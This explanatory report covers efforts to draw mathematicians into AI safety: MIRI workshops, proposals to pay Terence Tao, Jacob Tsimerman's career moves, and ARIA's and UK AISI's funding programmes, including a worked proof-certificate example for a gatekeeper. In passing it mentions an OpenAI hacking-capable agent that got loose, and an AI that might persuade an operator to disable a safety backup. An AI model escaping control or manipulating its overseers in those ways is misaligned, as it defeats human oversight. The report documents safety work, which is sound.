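Many good properties follow from this single condition, and the proofs share a pattern. If the prices lacked one of these properties, some trader could exploit that to make unlimited money. Suppose that no fast method can find a pattern in far-off digits of π, and that the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" well above one tenth. A trader who repeatedly sells those shares will get rich, so the prices must settle at one tenth. By the same reasoning, the prices of contradictory claims come to add up properly, and the market comes to trust its own future prices in roughly the sense sought at the 2012 workshop. "Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor exists by listing all the traders, giving each a limited budget, and each day finding prices at which the traders taken together can make almost nothing. That last step uses a fixed-point theorem, as the 2012 result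 did, but this time there is an algorithm. It is far too slow to run on anything of interest, and like its predecessors it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run.

Over four years, the workshops had turned the unclear problem of what it means to reason well about mathematics one hasn't finished working out into a definition with theorems about it. Reviewers who had read only the two preliminary papers could hardly have predicted this. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records a renewal at $3.75 million over three years, more than twice the earlier annual rate. Part of the reason was a machine learning researcher's strongly favourable review of logical induction. It was still as unclear as before how much the definition helps make real systems safe.

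In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, based on machine learning, and from August it ran workshops on that as well. The last event on its list, in July 2018, was a weekend for research interns. Later that year MIRI stopped publishing much of its new technical work by default, which made it hard for outside mathematicians to contribute, or even to find out what the current problems were. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. That year it also discontinued a programme that had for years reimbursed local groups of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers for holding their own small workshops. MIRI had funded these partly to find people to invite and hire.

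## What makes a famous mathematician change fields: money, interest or alarm?

MIRI found young mathematicians it could hire through its workshops, but the best-known visitors went back to their own subjects. By 2021 some people in AI safety were proposing to offer the most celebrated living mathematicians a great deal of money. They most often suggested Terence Tao of UCLA, who won the Fields Medal in 2006. The medal goes to at most four mathematicians under 40 every four years, and a winner can have almost any academic career in mathematics.

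### The plan to pay Terence Tao

The most detailed plan is Colbourn's (2023) *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, mostly written between November 2021 and November 2022. It proposes paying a Fields medallist, or anyone else whom leading alignment researchers would pick for a dream team, about $5 million to work on alignment for a year, regardless of results. Contracts could be as short as three months and, in principle, as large as $1 billion. The fellowship would begin with a two-week retreat, with all expenses paid and families welcome. Guests would read for the first week and spend the second talking to alignment researchers in seminars and over dinner. Those who were keen would then take a sabbatical and work mostly from home. UCLA might get $5 million for releasing Tao, who would get $10 million.

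Colbourn expected people to object that top mathematicians don't care about money. He replied that they may never have considered what they could do with it besides spend it on themselves. Someone who wants more good mathematics could found an institute or pay for scholarships. That is a fair answer, but the mathematician would still have to spend a year thinking hard about alignment, and people may not do their best thinking on one subject for the sake of another.

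He also thought the plan could backfire. Recruits might develop a taste for wealth and leave to build more powerful AI, or produce clever research that had nothing to do with the danger.

Before publishing the plan, he asked around privately for a prestigious organisation to run it. The main grantmakers knew of the idea, but none was keen enough to try even the retreat, and nobody was ever offered the $5 million. He was about to publish when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had been paying for AI safety work, collapsed in November 2022. By the time the plan appeared in March 2023, he had come to think a worldwide moratorium was more urgent.

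Yudkowsky had already looked into something similar. In a comment quoted by P., a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, he wrote that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao if Tao wanted to work on the problem. But every adviser he asked had told him that you cannot pay people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that MIRI had "extensively verified" this for university professors, though the comment doesn't describe how. Somebody at MIRI gave a sceptic of such plans a more specific reason: AI safety lacked good questions stated precisely enough for a mathematician to attack. Money might prompt a top mathematician to look for interesting questions there, but probably wouldn't be enough to change the person's focus. (Yudkowsky also doubted that eminent outsiders would do good alignment work if they came, which is a separate matter.)

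There are some counterexamples. The Chinese technology company Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists, although Colbourn notes that all four kept working close to their earlier research. A commenter replying to P. pointed out that Abhinav Kumar, who helped settle how to pack spheres most densely in 24 dimensions, left an associate professorship at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. His move fits the plan better if money was his reason, but the commenter could only guess that it was.

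### Who actually asked

People discussed approaching famous mathematicians far more often than they did it. These are the approaches from 2021 and 2022 that left some record.

| Approach | How far it went | Recorded reply |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, to Tao | Raised the subject in conversation, by his own account without explaining his full plan for a team of top scientists | None |
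| P. to Tao, June 2022 | Posted a draft email for criticism, then held it back because someone better placed was going to write | None |
| The better-placed person to Tao, 2022 | Planned | None |
| P. to Hassabis, June 2022 | Drafted an email urging him to assemble the team at once | None |
| An acquaintance to the Fields medallist Maxim Kontsevich, 2022 | Considered it | None |
| Colbourn to grantmakers and institutes | Made private enquiries | Not enough interest |
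| Jan Leike of OpenAI to Scott Aaronson, 2022 | Made a job offer | Accepted, for a year |

In a draft email to Tao, P. conceded that alignment might not be the most interesting problem for him, but said it was very important and urgent. Several readers thought the email would do harm. One pointed out that Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's judgement of what was urgent, and said the email should link to technical arguments instead of introductory courses. Another had noticed that cranks already tell Tao on his blog that he is spending his time badly, and expected him to ignore this email too. A third worried that each clumsy attempt would make the next one less likely to succeed.

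Other discussions produced only suggestions. In *Alternatively, has anyone considered… just asking him to?*, a commenter suggested asking the hundred or so best mathematicians in the world to work on AI safety, but admitted that MIRI would presumably have done so already if it made sense. In *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to assist mathematical reasoning*, someone proposed approaching Tao at a workshop. Another commenter complained of hearing this idea several times a year, with no argument for it except that he is famous for being very smart. The complaint was reasonable, because the case for recruiting theory builders, who are good at finding definitions, doesn't point to Tao in particular.

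The one approach that worked was to Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who was already half interested. He had known about alignment for years, and his former student Paul Christiano worked on it. Early in 2022 Aaronson wrote that only an irresistible technical problem would make him spend time on it. Readers of his blog then asked what would persuade him. According to a commenter on P.'s thread, he was provisionally willing to take a year's leave for $500,000. Leike's offer followed, and in June Aaronson announced that he was going to OpenAI. Colbourn concluded that all it took was a serious offer. That is roughly right, but Aaronson had already named his terms, so he was a much easier test than Tao would be. The money also paid for leave from his university job, which any academic would need, however interested.

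### Jacob Tsimerman changes his mind twice

Jacob Tsimerman's case is the best documented because he has explained himself to many reporters. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew translation of a Wall Street Journal profile, describes him as sceptical about AI for most of his career. He expected the systems to get stronger but doubted they would acquire anything like intuition or creativity. ChatGPT changed his mind in 2022. If it could chat about chocolate and write a poem, he saw no reason why it couldn't talk about mathematics and write equations. He became convinced that such systems would be extremely powerful, and soon began to worry that they would be too powerful.

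In the summer of 2025 he co-authored *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, about ways AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol*, which draws on an interview he gave to New Scientist, describes some of these scenarios. In one, nobody intends any harm, but AI systems are indifferent to people and crowd out food production. In others, AI agents deliberately turn on humanity, or countries use AI to fight wars more destructive than any before. He hoped that describing the danger concretely would help people work out countermeasures.

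By then Tsimerman was also losing confidence in his profession. Globes reports that he had stopped taking on graduate students unless their work involved AI, because he wasn't sure what future mathematics had. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) describes the only post then on his X account, a reply to the mathematician Daniel Litt. He wrote that he spent almost all his research time solving problems, and that if somebody proved the general form of the Zilber–Pink conjecture, his main research area would vanish. The professors, postdocs and students who work on special cases of the conjecture would all have to look for new problems, which he expected to be disorienting and to take a lot of energy.

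He received the Fields Medal in Philadelphia on 23 July 2026 and announced at the press conference afterwards that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. According to BetaKit, he considered AI safety the most important question of our time and thought the best place to work on it was inside a machine learning lab. He told New Scientist that events were moving very fast and this was the time to get involved. For years he had waited to see whether AI would become as useful as some researchers promised, then watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. There had also been safety incidents, including one the day before the congress in which an OpenAI agent capable of hacking got loose. His last doctoral students were about to finish, so it was a convenient time to leave.

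He was unimpressed by existing safety work. According to Qubit, he thought developers ask a model to be nice, check whether it is, and more or less stop there if it stays nice for long enough. He wanted stricter procedures that would prevent a model from performing certain operations until other conditions were met, but admitted that this was much easier to say than to do. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, compared the appointment to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager.

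Less than seven weeks later, in the week of 8 September, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, an independent non-profit that he had founded with Andrew Critch. Jackson reports that he did this instead of taking the OpenAI job, and that the institute will cooperate with OpenAI and other AI labs. In an interview with Be Giant that week, he said his priority was "the science of superintelligence", in particular how to work out from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. He also said he would be thrilled if somebody else made superintelligence safe before the institute opened. These are good reasons to work on the problem, but they would apply equally at OpenAI, so they don't explain why he stopped thinking that a lab was the best place to do it. He may have decided that being independent would make it easier to cooperate with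 several labs.

In *Requiem for a Field?*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, suggested less idealistic motives. OpenAI can pay far more than a university, even to a Fields medallist. A medallist also has no bigger prize left to win, and Tsimerman had quit after reaching the top once before, when he gave up mathematics competitions following a perfect score at the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad. Woit also thought AI was spoiling competition among mathematicians, who have strong norms about crediting whoever had an idea first, because AI agents don't follow those norms.

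His September decision to leave OpenAI for a new charity that is still looking for donors makes money an unlikely motive, whatever the two salaries were. Woit's other suggestions are harder to dismiss, because they would explain why a man at the top of pure mathematics might leave it in 2026. But they don't explain why he chose safety over helping to build the systems that were winning, or why he was writing about human extinction a year before he had the medal.

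### Twenty colleagues

Few mathematicians have spent four years thinking about AI, as Tsimerman had. Xiaoyu He, another academic mathematician, has been trying to persuade colleagues one at a time. When AI comes up, he tells them how dangerous he thinks it is and recommends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He estimates that about 20 people he knows now put the chance of catastrophe above 5%.

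This is his own estimate of his friends' beliefs, and some of them might have changed their minds anyway, given the news. Still, 20 people is a better result than any of the emails to famous strangers achieved, and he attributes it to trust. These conversations tend to drift towards more comfortable topics, and he sometimes has to be forceful to keep them on the subject. He thinks this plausibly works only because he already has a good relationship with the colleague or student. He has considered approaching ten times as many people, including those he knows only slightly, and writing publicly for mathematicians, but both seem to him more demanding, riskier and less effective. Someone else found that recommending the book fails without a long preamble or unusual personal influence, and now sends people a shorter review of it.

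Xiaoyu He also noticed that his colleagues' reactions had changed. In 2025 they responded to the argument with incredulous stares. In 2026 they still stared, but they also asked him what they should do now, and he had no good answer.

He worries most that some of them are finding an answer without him. He describes senior people, some of whom have run leading research groups for decades, going to OpenAI without having considered the risk of extinction for even five minutes. He mainly wants to reach them before they accept. Getting them to work on alignment would be a bonus, which he expects to be much harder. On this evidence, the number of mathematicians joining AI companies is a poor measure of how many are worried about safety. Tsimerman was going to OpenAI because of the danger, while others were going because their old work seemed to be becoming pointless.

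### Alarm about mathematics, alarm about safety

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Hemmadi reports that Tsimerman had tried this problem. The model's chain of reasoning ran to 125 pages, and Tsimerman told the Wall Street Journal that his head would have started to hurt by page 12. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The Anthropic employee who announced it had been Tsimerman's doctoral student.

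Even so, when a reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the Philadelphia congress that month, many were surprisingly optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. They mostly used AI to find techniques in parts of the literature they didn't know. Yu Deng, who received a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, expected AI to help mathematicians by handling technical details, while people kept redefining which details counted as technical. Tsimerman was confident that AI would very soon be far better than professionals at what they currently do, and mostly wanted people to "grapple with that reality".

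Mathematicians grew more worried about AI in September. On Tuesday the 8th, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. That Friday, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which had more than 7,200 signatures by the following Wednesday. The Association for Human Mathematics started the same week.

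The medallists used "misalignment" to mean that AI companies want different things from mathematicians, not to mean the AI safety problem. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports the declaration's argument that the companies race to solve famous problems to show off their models, while mathematics exists to increase human understanding. Mass-produced proofs could damage the culture that sustains it. The declaration also covers plagiarism, credit and rushed announcements. Its signatories connect these issues to "broader alignment issues" in other professions and in society as a whole, but someone could agree with the whole complaint and still consider human extinction far-fetched.

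The replies were also about mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes one by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The other is by Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who thinks it naive to complain that companies have commercial aims and points out that universities rewarded sheer output long before machines became good at producing it. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign and published his explanation on 17 September. A missing signature therefore doesn't show indifference to the subject, and the list of names is even weaker evidence of who fears for human safety.

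Tao did sign the declaration. He had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years, and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett quotes a blog post from that week in which Tao went beyond complaints about his profession, writing that the situation had deteriorated markedly and that companies were racing to build very powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". People had wanted to pay him $5 million to think about the dangers of AI, but he became publicly worried about the AI race without any such offer, after seeing its effect on mathematics. Signing a declaration is a much smaller step than changing fields, however.

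AI kept solving problems, and in October OpenAI released results on 372 open questions. Michael Groechenig, a mathematician at the University of Toronto Mississauga, said in Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?* that AI would not exist without the knowledge that mathematicians had maintained for generations. Someone who feels that way has a grievance against the AI companies and perhaps less reason to stay in their old job, but no particular reason to take up alignment.

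### Weighing the motives

There is no record of anyone offering a leading mathematician millions of dollars to work on alignment, so the case that money won't persuade such people is weaker than Yudkowsky's advisers suggested. Smaller sums clearly matter, because a professor who wants to spend a year on something else needs funding for the leave. But in the two well-documented moves, Aaronson and Tsimerman had each been thinking about the subject for years before anyone offered them a job.

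Interest seems to decide which part of the problem a person works on. Qubit notes that Tsimerman became known for bringing a concept from mathematical logic into algebraic geometry, and he now hopes to apply pure mathematics to neural networks. Researchers from cryptography and other fields have founded RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, to turn vague safety goals into precise definitions, as they were already known for doing. They also write of a "limited window" for this work, so they feel urgency as well as interest.

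For Tsimerman, alarm about safety came first and is the motive he gives most consistently. Alarm about mathematics probably made it easier for him to change fields. Alarm about mathematics is now common among mathematicians and makes them readier to listen to someone like Xiaoyu He, but it can also lead them directly to a job at an AI company. Alarm about safety is rarer, and it doesn't reliably lead people into safety research either. Xiaoyu He doesn't report that any of his 20 colleagues has taken it up.

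The evidence on motives comes from very few people. Aaronson and Tsimerman have explained their decisions at length. Much less is known about what persuaded Daniel Murfet, the founders of RESI, and Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who does safety research at OpenAI. One more unusual case could change the order of the three motives. The sample is also skewed towards people who moved, because mathematicians who felt the same alarm but stayed in their field had no move to announce.

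## What have public funders paid mathematicians to work on?

Since 2024, two British public bodies have offered to pay academics to work on AI safety, with different ideas of what mathematicians could contribute. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs technical work that it thinks won't happen without its money, started from a single plan for making AI safe and asked researchers to develop the theory the plan lacked. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published open problems by academic discipline and invited researchers to go straight to those in their own.

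### A gatekeeper for AI systems

ARIA has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, according to the programme page (*Safeguarded AI*). The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and has spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is reliable.

In his plan, people write a world model with help from AI. This is a mathematical description of the part of the world where a system will act. They also write a specification of what must or must not happen there. The system must come with a proof certificate, which is an argument that its behaviour in the world model satisfies the specification, written so that a simple program can check it. A gatekeeper checks the certificate and blocks any behaviour that lacks one.

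Suppose an AI system controls the pump that empties a storm-water tank. The tank overflows if the water reaches level 10, and the job ends when the water reaches level 0. The AI tries to pump when electricity is cheap, which sometimes means waiting.

*World model.* Whatever the pump does, the level changes by at most one each minute. With the pump at full power, the level rises by one with probability *p* and otherwise falls by one. Nobody knows *p* exactly, because it depends on the rain, but the modellers are confident it is at most 1/3. The world model is therefore a class of models, one for each value of *p* from 0 to 1/3.

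*Specification.* In every model in the class, the probability that the tank overflows before it is empty must be at most 1%.

*Proof certificate.* This concerns a simple backup controller that always pumps at full power. Give level 10 a score of 1, level 9 a score of 1/2, level 8 a score of 1/4, and so on, halving each time. After a minute of full pumping, the average score is the present score multiplied by

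2*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = 1/2 + 3*p*/2,

which is at most 1 whenever *p* is at most 1/3. So the score never rises on average, and the probability of ever reaching a score of 1 can't be more than the present score. (In the same way, a gambler with £1 who plays only fair or unfavourable games can't reach £128 more than one time in 128.) Level 3 has a score of 1/128, or about 0.8%, which meets the specification. Level 4 has a score of 1/64, which doesn't.

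After checking the certificate, the gatekeeper lets the AI take any action while the level is 2 or below, because the level can be at most 3 a minute later. If the level reaches 3, the backup takes over until the tank is empty.

The 1% limit holds even if the AI is an enormous neural network that nobody understands, because the proof needs only the backup controller and the limit on how fast the level can change. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (April 2024), a call for theory proposals, describes training backup controllers of this kind as the most promising approach.

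### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The certificate doesn't cover storms that the modellers thought impossible. Even though the proof is correct, the backup lets the tank overflow from level 3 about 4% of the time if *p* is really 0.4, and 30% of the time if *p* is 1/2.

The modellers could widen the class to allow *p* up to 0.4. The worst-case probability of overflow is then 0.9% from level 1 but 2.2% from level 2, so only level 1 meets the specification. The AI could raise the level from 1 to 2 in a minute, so the gatekeeper could never let it control the pump. A wider class protects against more surprises, but if the class is too wide, the protected system can't do anything useful.

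A tank is also much easier to model than most things people want AI to manage. The model above leaves out the operator, whom a clever system might persuade to switch off the backup. Modellers can add the operator once they have thought of this, but the model will still omit any danger nobody has thought of.

ARIA anticipated part of this objection. Its 2024 call requires a proof to cover every model in a class, because relying on a single set of probabilities would overstate what is known. ARIA also wants people to be able to revise models and specifications as they learn more. Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, adds monitoring while a system runs. Software would compare incoming observations with the model and flag anything inconsistent. A monitor on the tank might detect the level rising more often than one minute in three and raise an alarm.

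These answers are good for gradual departures from a model, such as a wet month, but weaker against a sudden event or an AI that finds a route to harm outside the model. The objection was most serious for the original programme's largest ambition, a joint model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A network of safeguarding AI systems would have used that model to check that no AI, including any of themselves, was about to cause a catastrophe. Ammann herself suggests a less ambitious aim for climate, epidemics and the economy: checking that models are consistent instead of proving them correct.

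### What the theory call asked for

Modelling the tank takes only a Markov chain, a simple model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A model of an electricity grid has to combine differential equations for the current with descriptions of random breakdowns, software, and people trading power. Different groups of mathematicians study each of these and often don't know each other's concepts. In April 2024 ARIA asked for a common language for describing them all.

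ARIA wanted one or more languages for writing world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates, with rules for which expressions are allowed (syntax) and what mathematical object each expression stands for (formal semantics). The final product was to be a single definition about as long as a dissertation, with one grant recipient as lead author. ARIA hoped it might matter as much as Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

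The call includes a long list of things the language might do:

- **Represent many kinds of system.** The list names more than 20 kinds of model, including partial differential equations, games with many players, and large language models.
- **Combine kinds of uncertainty.** Sometimes the odds are known, sometimes several things could happen and nobody knows the odds, and sometimes a process may give no result. ARIA suggests credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, as a starting point for combining the first two. The range of values for *p* in the tank gives a credal set.
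- **Join models together.** One system's output might set another's parameters, or two systems might run side by side and have to agree at their boundary.
- **Check several kinds of certificate.** The tank's score belongs to one kind on the list, based on supermartingales, which are random quantities that never rise on average.
- **Handle a neural network with 100 million parameters** without treating it as a sealed box.
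- **Track changes,** so that a small edit to a model requires only a small repair to the proof.

Joining models is difficult because certificates for separate components may not hold once the components are connected. Suppose the first tank empties into a second, whose certificate also relies on *p* being at most 1/3. When the first tank's backup starts pumping at full power, it sends more water into the second tank, which may push *p* above 1/3 there. Engineers need rules for when they can combine two certificates and what each component must guarantee to the other.

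This is why the call leans towards category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them and how those maps compose. Category theorists often draw processes as string diagrams, which are boxes joined by wires, with exact rules for joining and rearranging the pieces. ARIA named these diagrams among the themes it welcomed, but was open to other approaches compatible with probability and causal reasoning.

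No applicant had to solve the whole problem, or even know all the concepts on the list. Each had to pick a subproblem that any successful plan might plausibly depend on, and the proposal had to do four things:

1. define the subproblem by several formal criteria, of a kind that somebody could in principle type into a proof assistant such as Lean;
2. identify where earlier work falls short of those criteria;
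3. explain how the project differs from what the applicant would have done without ARIA;
4. compare two or three possible approaches.

ARIA expected most measures of success to be theorems, such as a proof that some construction has three desired properties. It also planned to survey the recipients confidentially twice a year, asking whose results the others were using and who was good to work with, to estimate each project's Shapley value. This concept from game theory measures how much the group's total improves when a project joins, averaged over every possible order in which the projects could join one at a time.

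ARIA took one unclear problem and asked mathematicians to formulate well-posed problems within it. It expected some of these to be badly stated or intractable, and a recipient who discovered this could switch to another problem after discussing it with the programme director. This allowance is sensible because a person can satisfy a list of formal criteria and then find that the resulting definition doesn't fit with anyone else's.

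The terms suited people who would have to step back from existing jobs. ARIA offered to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time and encouraged group members to commit most of theirs. It would also accept early-career researchers as project leaders, and was interested in makers of mathematics videos and interactive tutorials who could explain the more obscure concepts to engineers. It did not yet want proposals to build software. Applications were open from 11 April to 28 May 2024. ARIA set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. A second phase of about £1.9 million was to run from September 2025 to September 2026.

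### Twenty-two projects

ARIA funded more theory projects than it had planned. Its page of grant recipients, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 across both phases, without separating the two. On the original budgets for both phases, the projects would average about £245,000 each.

Nine of the 22 titles mention category theory or one of its tools, such as David Jaz Myers's "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI" and Nicola Gambino's "Profunctors". Most of the others concern the verification of programs and random processes, or the logic behind programming languages. None mentions number theory, geometry or complexity theory. ARIA recruited mainly from communities that already studied how to describe and combine processes, as one would expect from its list of welcome themes.

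Sixteen of the projects are at universities, three of them at Oxford. The rest belong to small research organisations, one company and two independent researchers. ARIA doesn't give job titles, but the leaders range from senior professors, such as the computer scientist Nobuko Yoshida at Oxford, to people without a university post. ARIA also doesn't report how much of their time they gave. A professor who took up the offer to spend 80% of their time on a project for a full year would have made AI safety their main research, at least if work on the semantics of modelling languages counts as AI safety, but someone who supervised a postdoc for an afternoon a week would not have. One leader, Vanessa Kosoy, already worked on AI safety.

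It is hard to tell what mathematics the grants have produced. Ammann's reading list includes "Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning", an April 2026 paper by Myers and Matteo Capucci, who leads another of the theory projects. A Lyapunov function is similar to the tank's score, but for systems without randomness. It assigns a number to each state, and if the number keeps falling, the system settles down. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component is guaranteed to behave well provided its inputs do. The title therefore describes the two-tank problem, or one very like it.

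The list also includes "Neural model checking" (2024), by Mirco Giacobbe and three colleagues. Giacobbe's ARIA project is on supermartingale certificates. For a complicated system, nobody can write down a suitable score by hand, but a neural network can learn one. The network may be wrong, so a separate, trusted program has to check the score, which usually takes far less computation than finding it. Both papers address questions the programme needs to answer, but Ammann presents them as further reading and doesn't identify them as results of the grants. The second came out in the year the grants began.

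The dissertation-length definition would be a better test, because it was supposed to combine the separate results. In May 2026, two years after the call, Ammann still described a reference definition of the languages as something the programme aimed to deliver.

### ARIA changes direction

ARIA had planned to follow the theory with a large machine learning project. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) describes an £18 million grant to one organisation, which would train AI systems to write world models and search for proofs. Up to five teams received three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals.

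In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to buy, including skill at formal proof, now seemed likely to arrive without it. When he told colleagues that he would probably reject all the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive soon agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tooling side of the programme, which includes the theory.

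ARIA made a second cancellation in 2026. It had been funding teams to prepare uses of its gatekeeper in physical settings such as energy networks and clinical trials, but dropped the next round in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA explained that the programme had rested partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had proved false. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him. She had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, which runs joint fellowships with the Fields Institute.

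The revised thesis also drops ARIA's 2024 aim of building agreement that the world should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. By 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement had become less likely, and the programme turned to helping society withstand AI-related harm, starting with software that attackers can't break into. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now send data over the internet instead of their own wires.

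None of this changed the theory recipients' contracts, funding or objectives. If anything, the mathematics became more ambitious. The language is now meant to handle infinite-dimensional state spaces, requiring only that they be σ-compact, which means that a sequence of compact pieces covers the whole space. The usual infinite-dimensional spaces of functions fail this condition under the usual notion of distance, so someone modelling the temperature at every point in a room would have to choose a weaker notion of closeness. Choices like this are a large part of the work, and no formal criterion in a 2024 proposal could have settled them all in advance.

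Specifications have changed too. Ammann's example is a limit on the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. AI agents will be the main users of the language, while people will mostly check specifications and assumptions, where mistakes now matter most.

The move to cybersecurity makes the modelling objection less serious, though ARIA's stated reasons for it were urgency and faster feedback. A firewall is a program, so its code already has an exact meaning, and the modellers need to describe much less of the outside world. By contrast, one ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry while building models of drug supply chains. Formal verification also has a good precedent in cybersecurity. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software held up against sustained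 attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter.

The purpose of the work has changed a great deal since 2024, though a mathematician who joined that year may still be doing much the same work each day. The theory was originally meant to help contain AI systems that might otherwise escape human control. Its first major use is now likely to be making ordinary software more secure. This is useful, and it would remove some of the openings that a dangerous AI could exploit, but it addresses the problem ARIA first described to applicants less directly.

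### A menu for eleven disciplines

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. OpenAI later added £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and other new partners included Microsoft and an Australian government institute. By February 2026 the project's funding totalled £27 million.

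The project has two broad goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. Neither is a well-posed problem. UK AISI's approach was to translate them into questions for particular disciplines and, in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, it advises readers to skip directly to their own subject. A partner's version of the call, CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, lists 11 areas, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental:

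1. information theory and cryptography
2. complexity theory
3. economic theory and game theory
4. probabilistic methods
5. learning theory
6. evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. cognitive science
8. interpretability
9. the design and evaluation of benchmarks
10. methods for post-training and elicitation
11. experiments on monitoring AI and on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses

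UK AISI put theory first deliberately. It wrote on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, that it had chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told users of a Lean forum in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025) that a core theme was getting more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theory to work on safety, including people who had never done so. When a reader asked, "Why complexity theory?", Irving replied with a link to the list of problems.

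The link leads to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, which asks for formal guarantees and impossibility results about ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. A complexity theorist would recognise the kind of result wanted. But the same page suggests that the area still lacks some basic concepts, and that formalising them could help as much as the definition of entropy helped information theory. Claude Shannon's 1948 definition gave engineers an exact measure of how far they could compress a message. Finding a comparable definition for AI safety would be work for a theory builder. The menu therefore includes both well-posed and unclear problems, though it sorts them all by discipline.

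### The terms of a grant

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Applicants had six weeks to send a first application, in which they chose a research area, stated a problem in up to 500 words, and listed up to five relevant publications or other outputs. The first of the five criteria required the problem statement to be "well-defined".

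Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, a specialist assigned by UK AISI. A panel that excluded the sponsors made the final assessment. The sponsor's help may have been the most valuable part of the scheme for a newcomer, because the sponsor could point out early that a problem was already solved or that a solution wouldn't help. ARIA's applicants, by contrast, had to work out their formal criteria before anyone at the agency assessed the proposal.

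The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing time for those who needed it. UK AISI's *How to apply* says the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a report on agreed milestones, and asks for a final report. These are ordinary conditions for public money, and they suit an experiment or a proof with a clear route to completion. They are more awkward for someone who may spend six months trying definitions that don't work, unless the sponsor agrees to milestones that allow for this.

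Time is another constraint. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects the institute funds directly and six to 24 months for projects in general. The institute wanted work to begin within two weeks of signing the agreement. One person at an information session pointed out that this left no time to recruit anybody. A professor can prove a theorem in six months, but moving into the field takes at least a year, so such a short grant can't pay for the move by itself.

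### Sixty grants

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If they share the whole £27 million, the average grant is £450,000, nearly twice ARIA's average for theory.

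Some of the funding went to very senior people. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who both hold named chairs in economics, are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. One of their questions is whether designers could control an AI's behaviour in new ways by making it forget things, which nobody can do reliably to a human employee.

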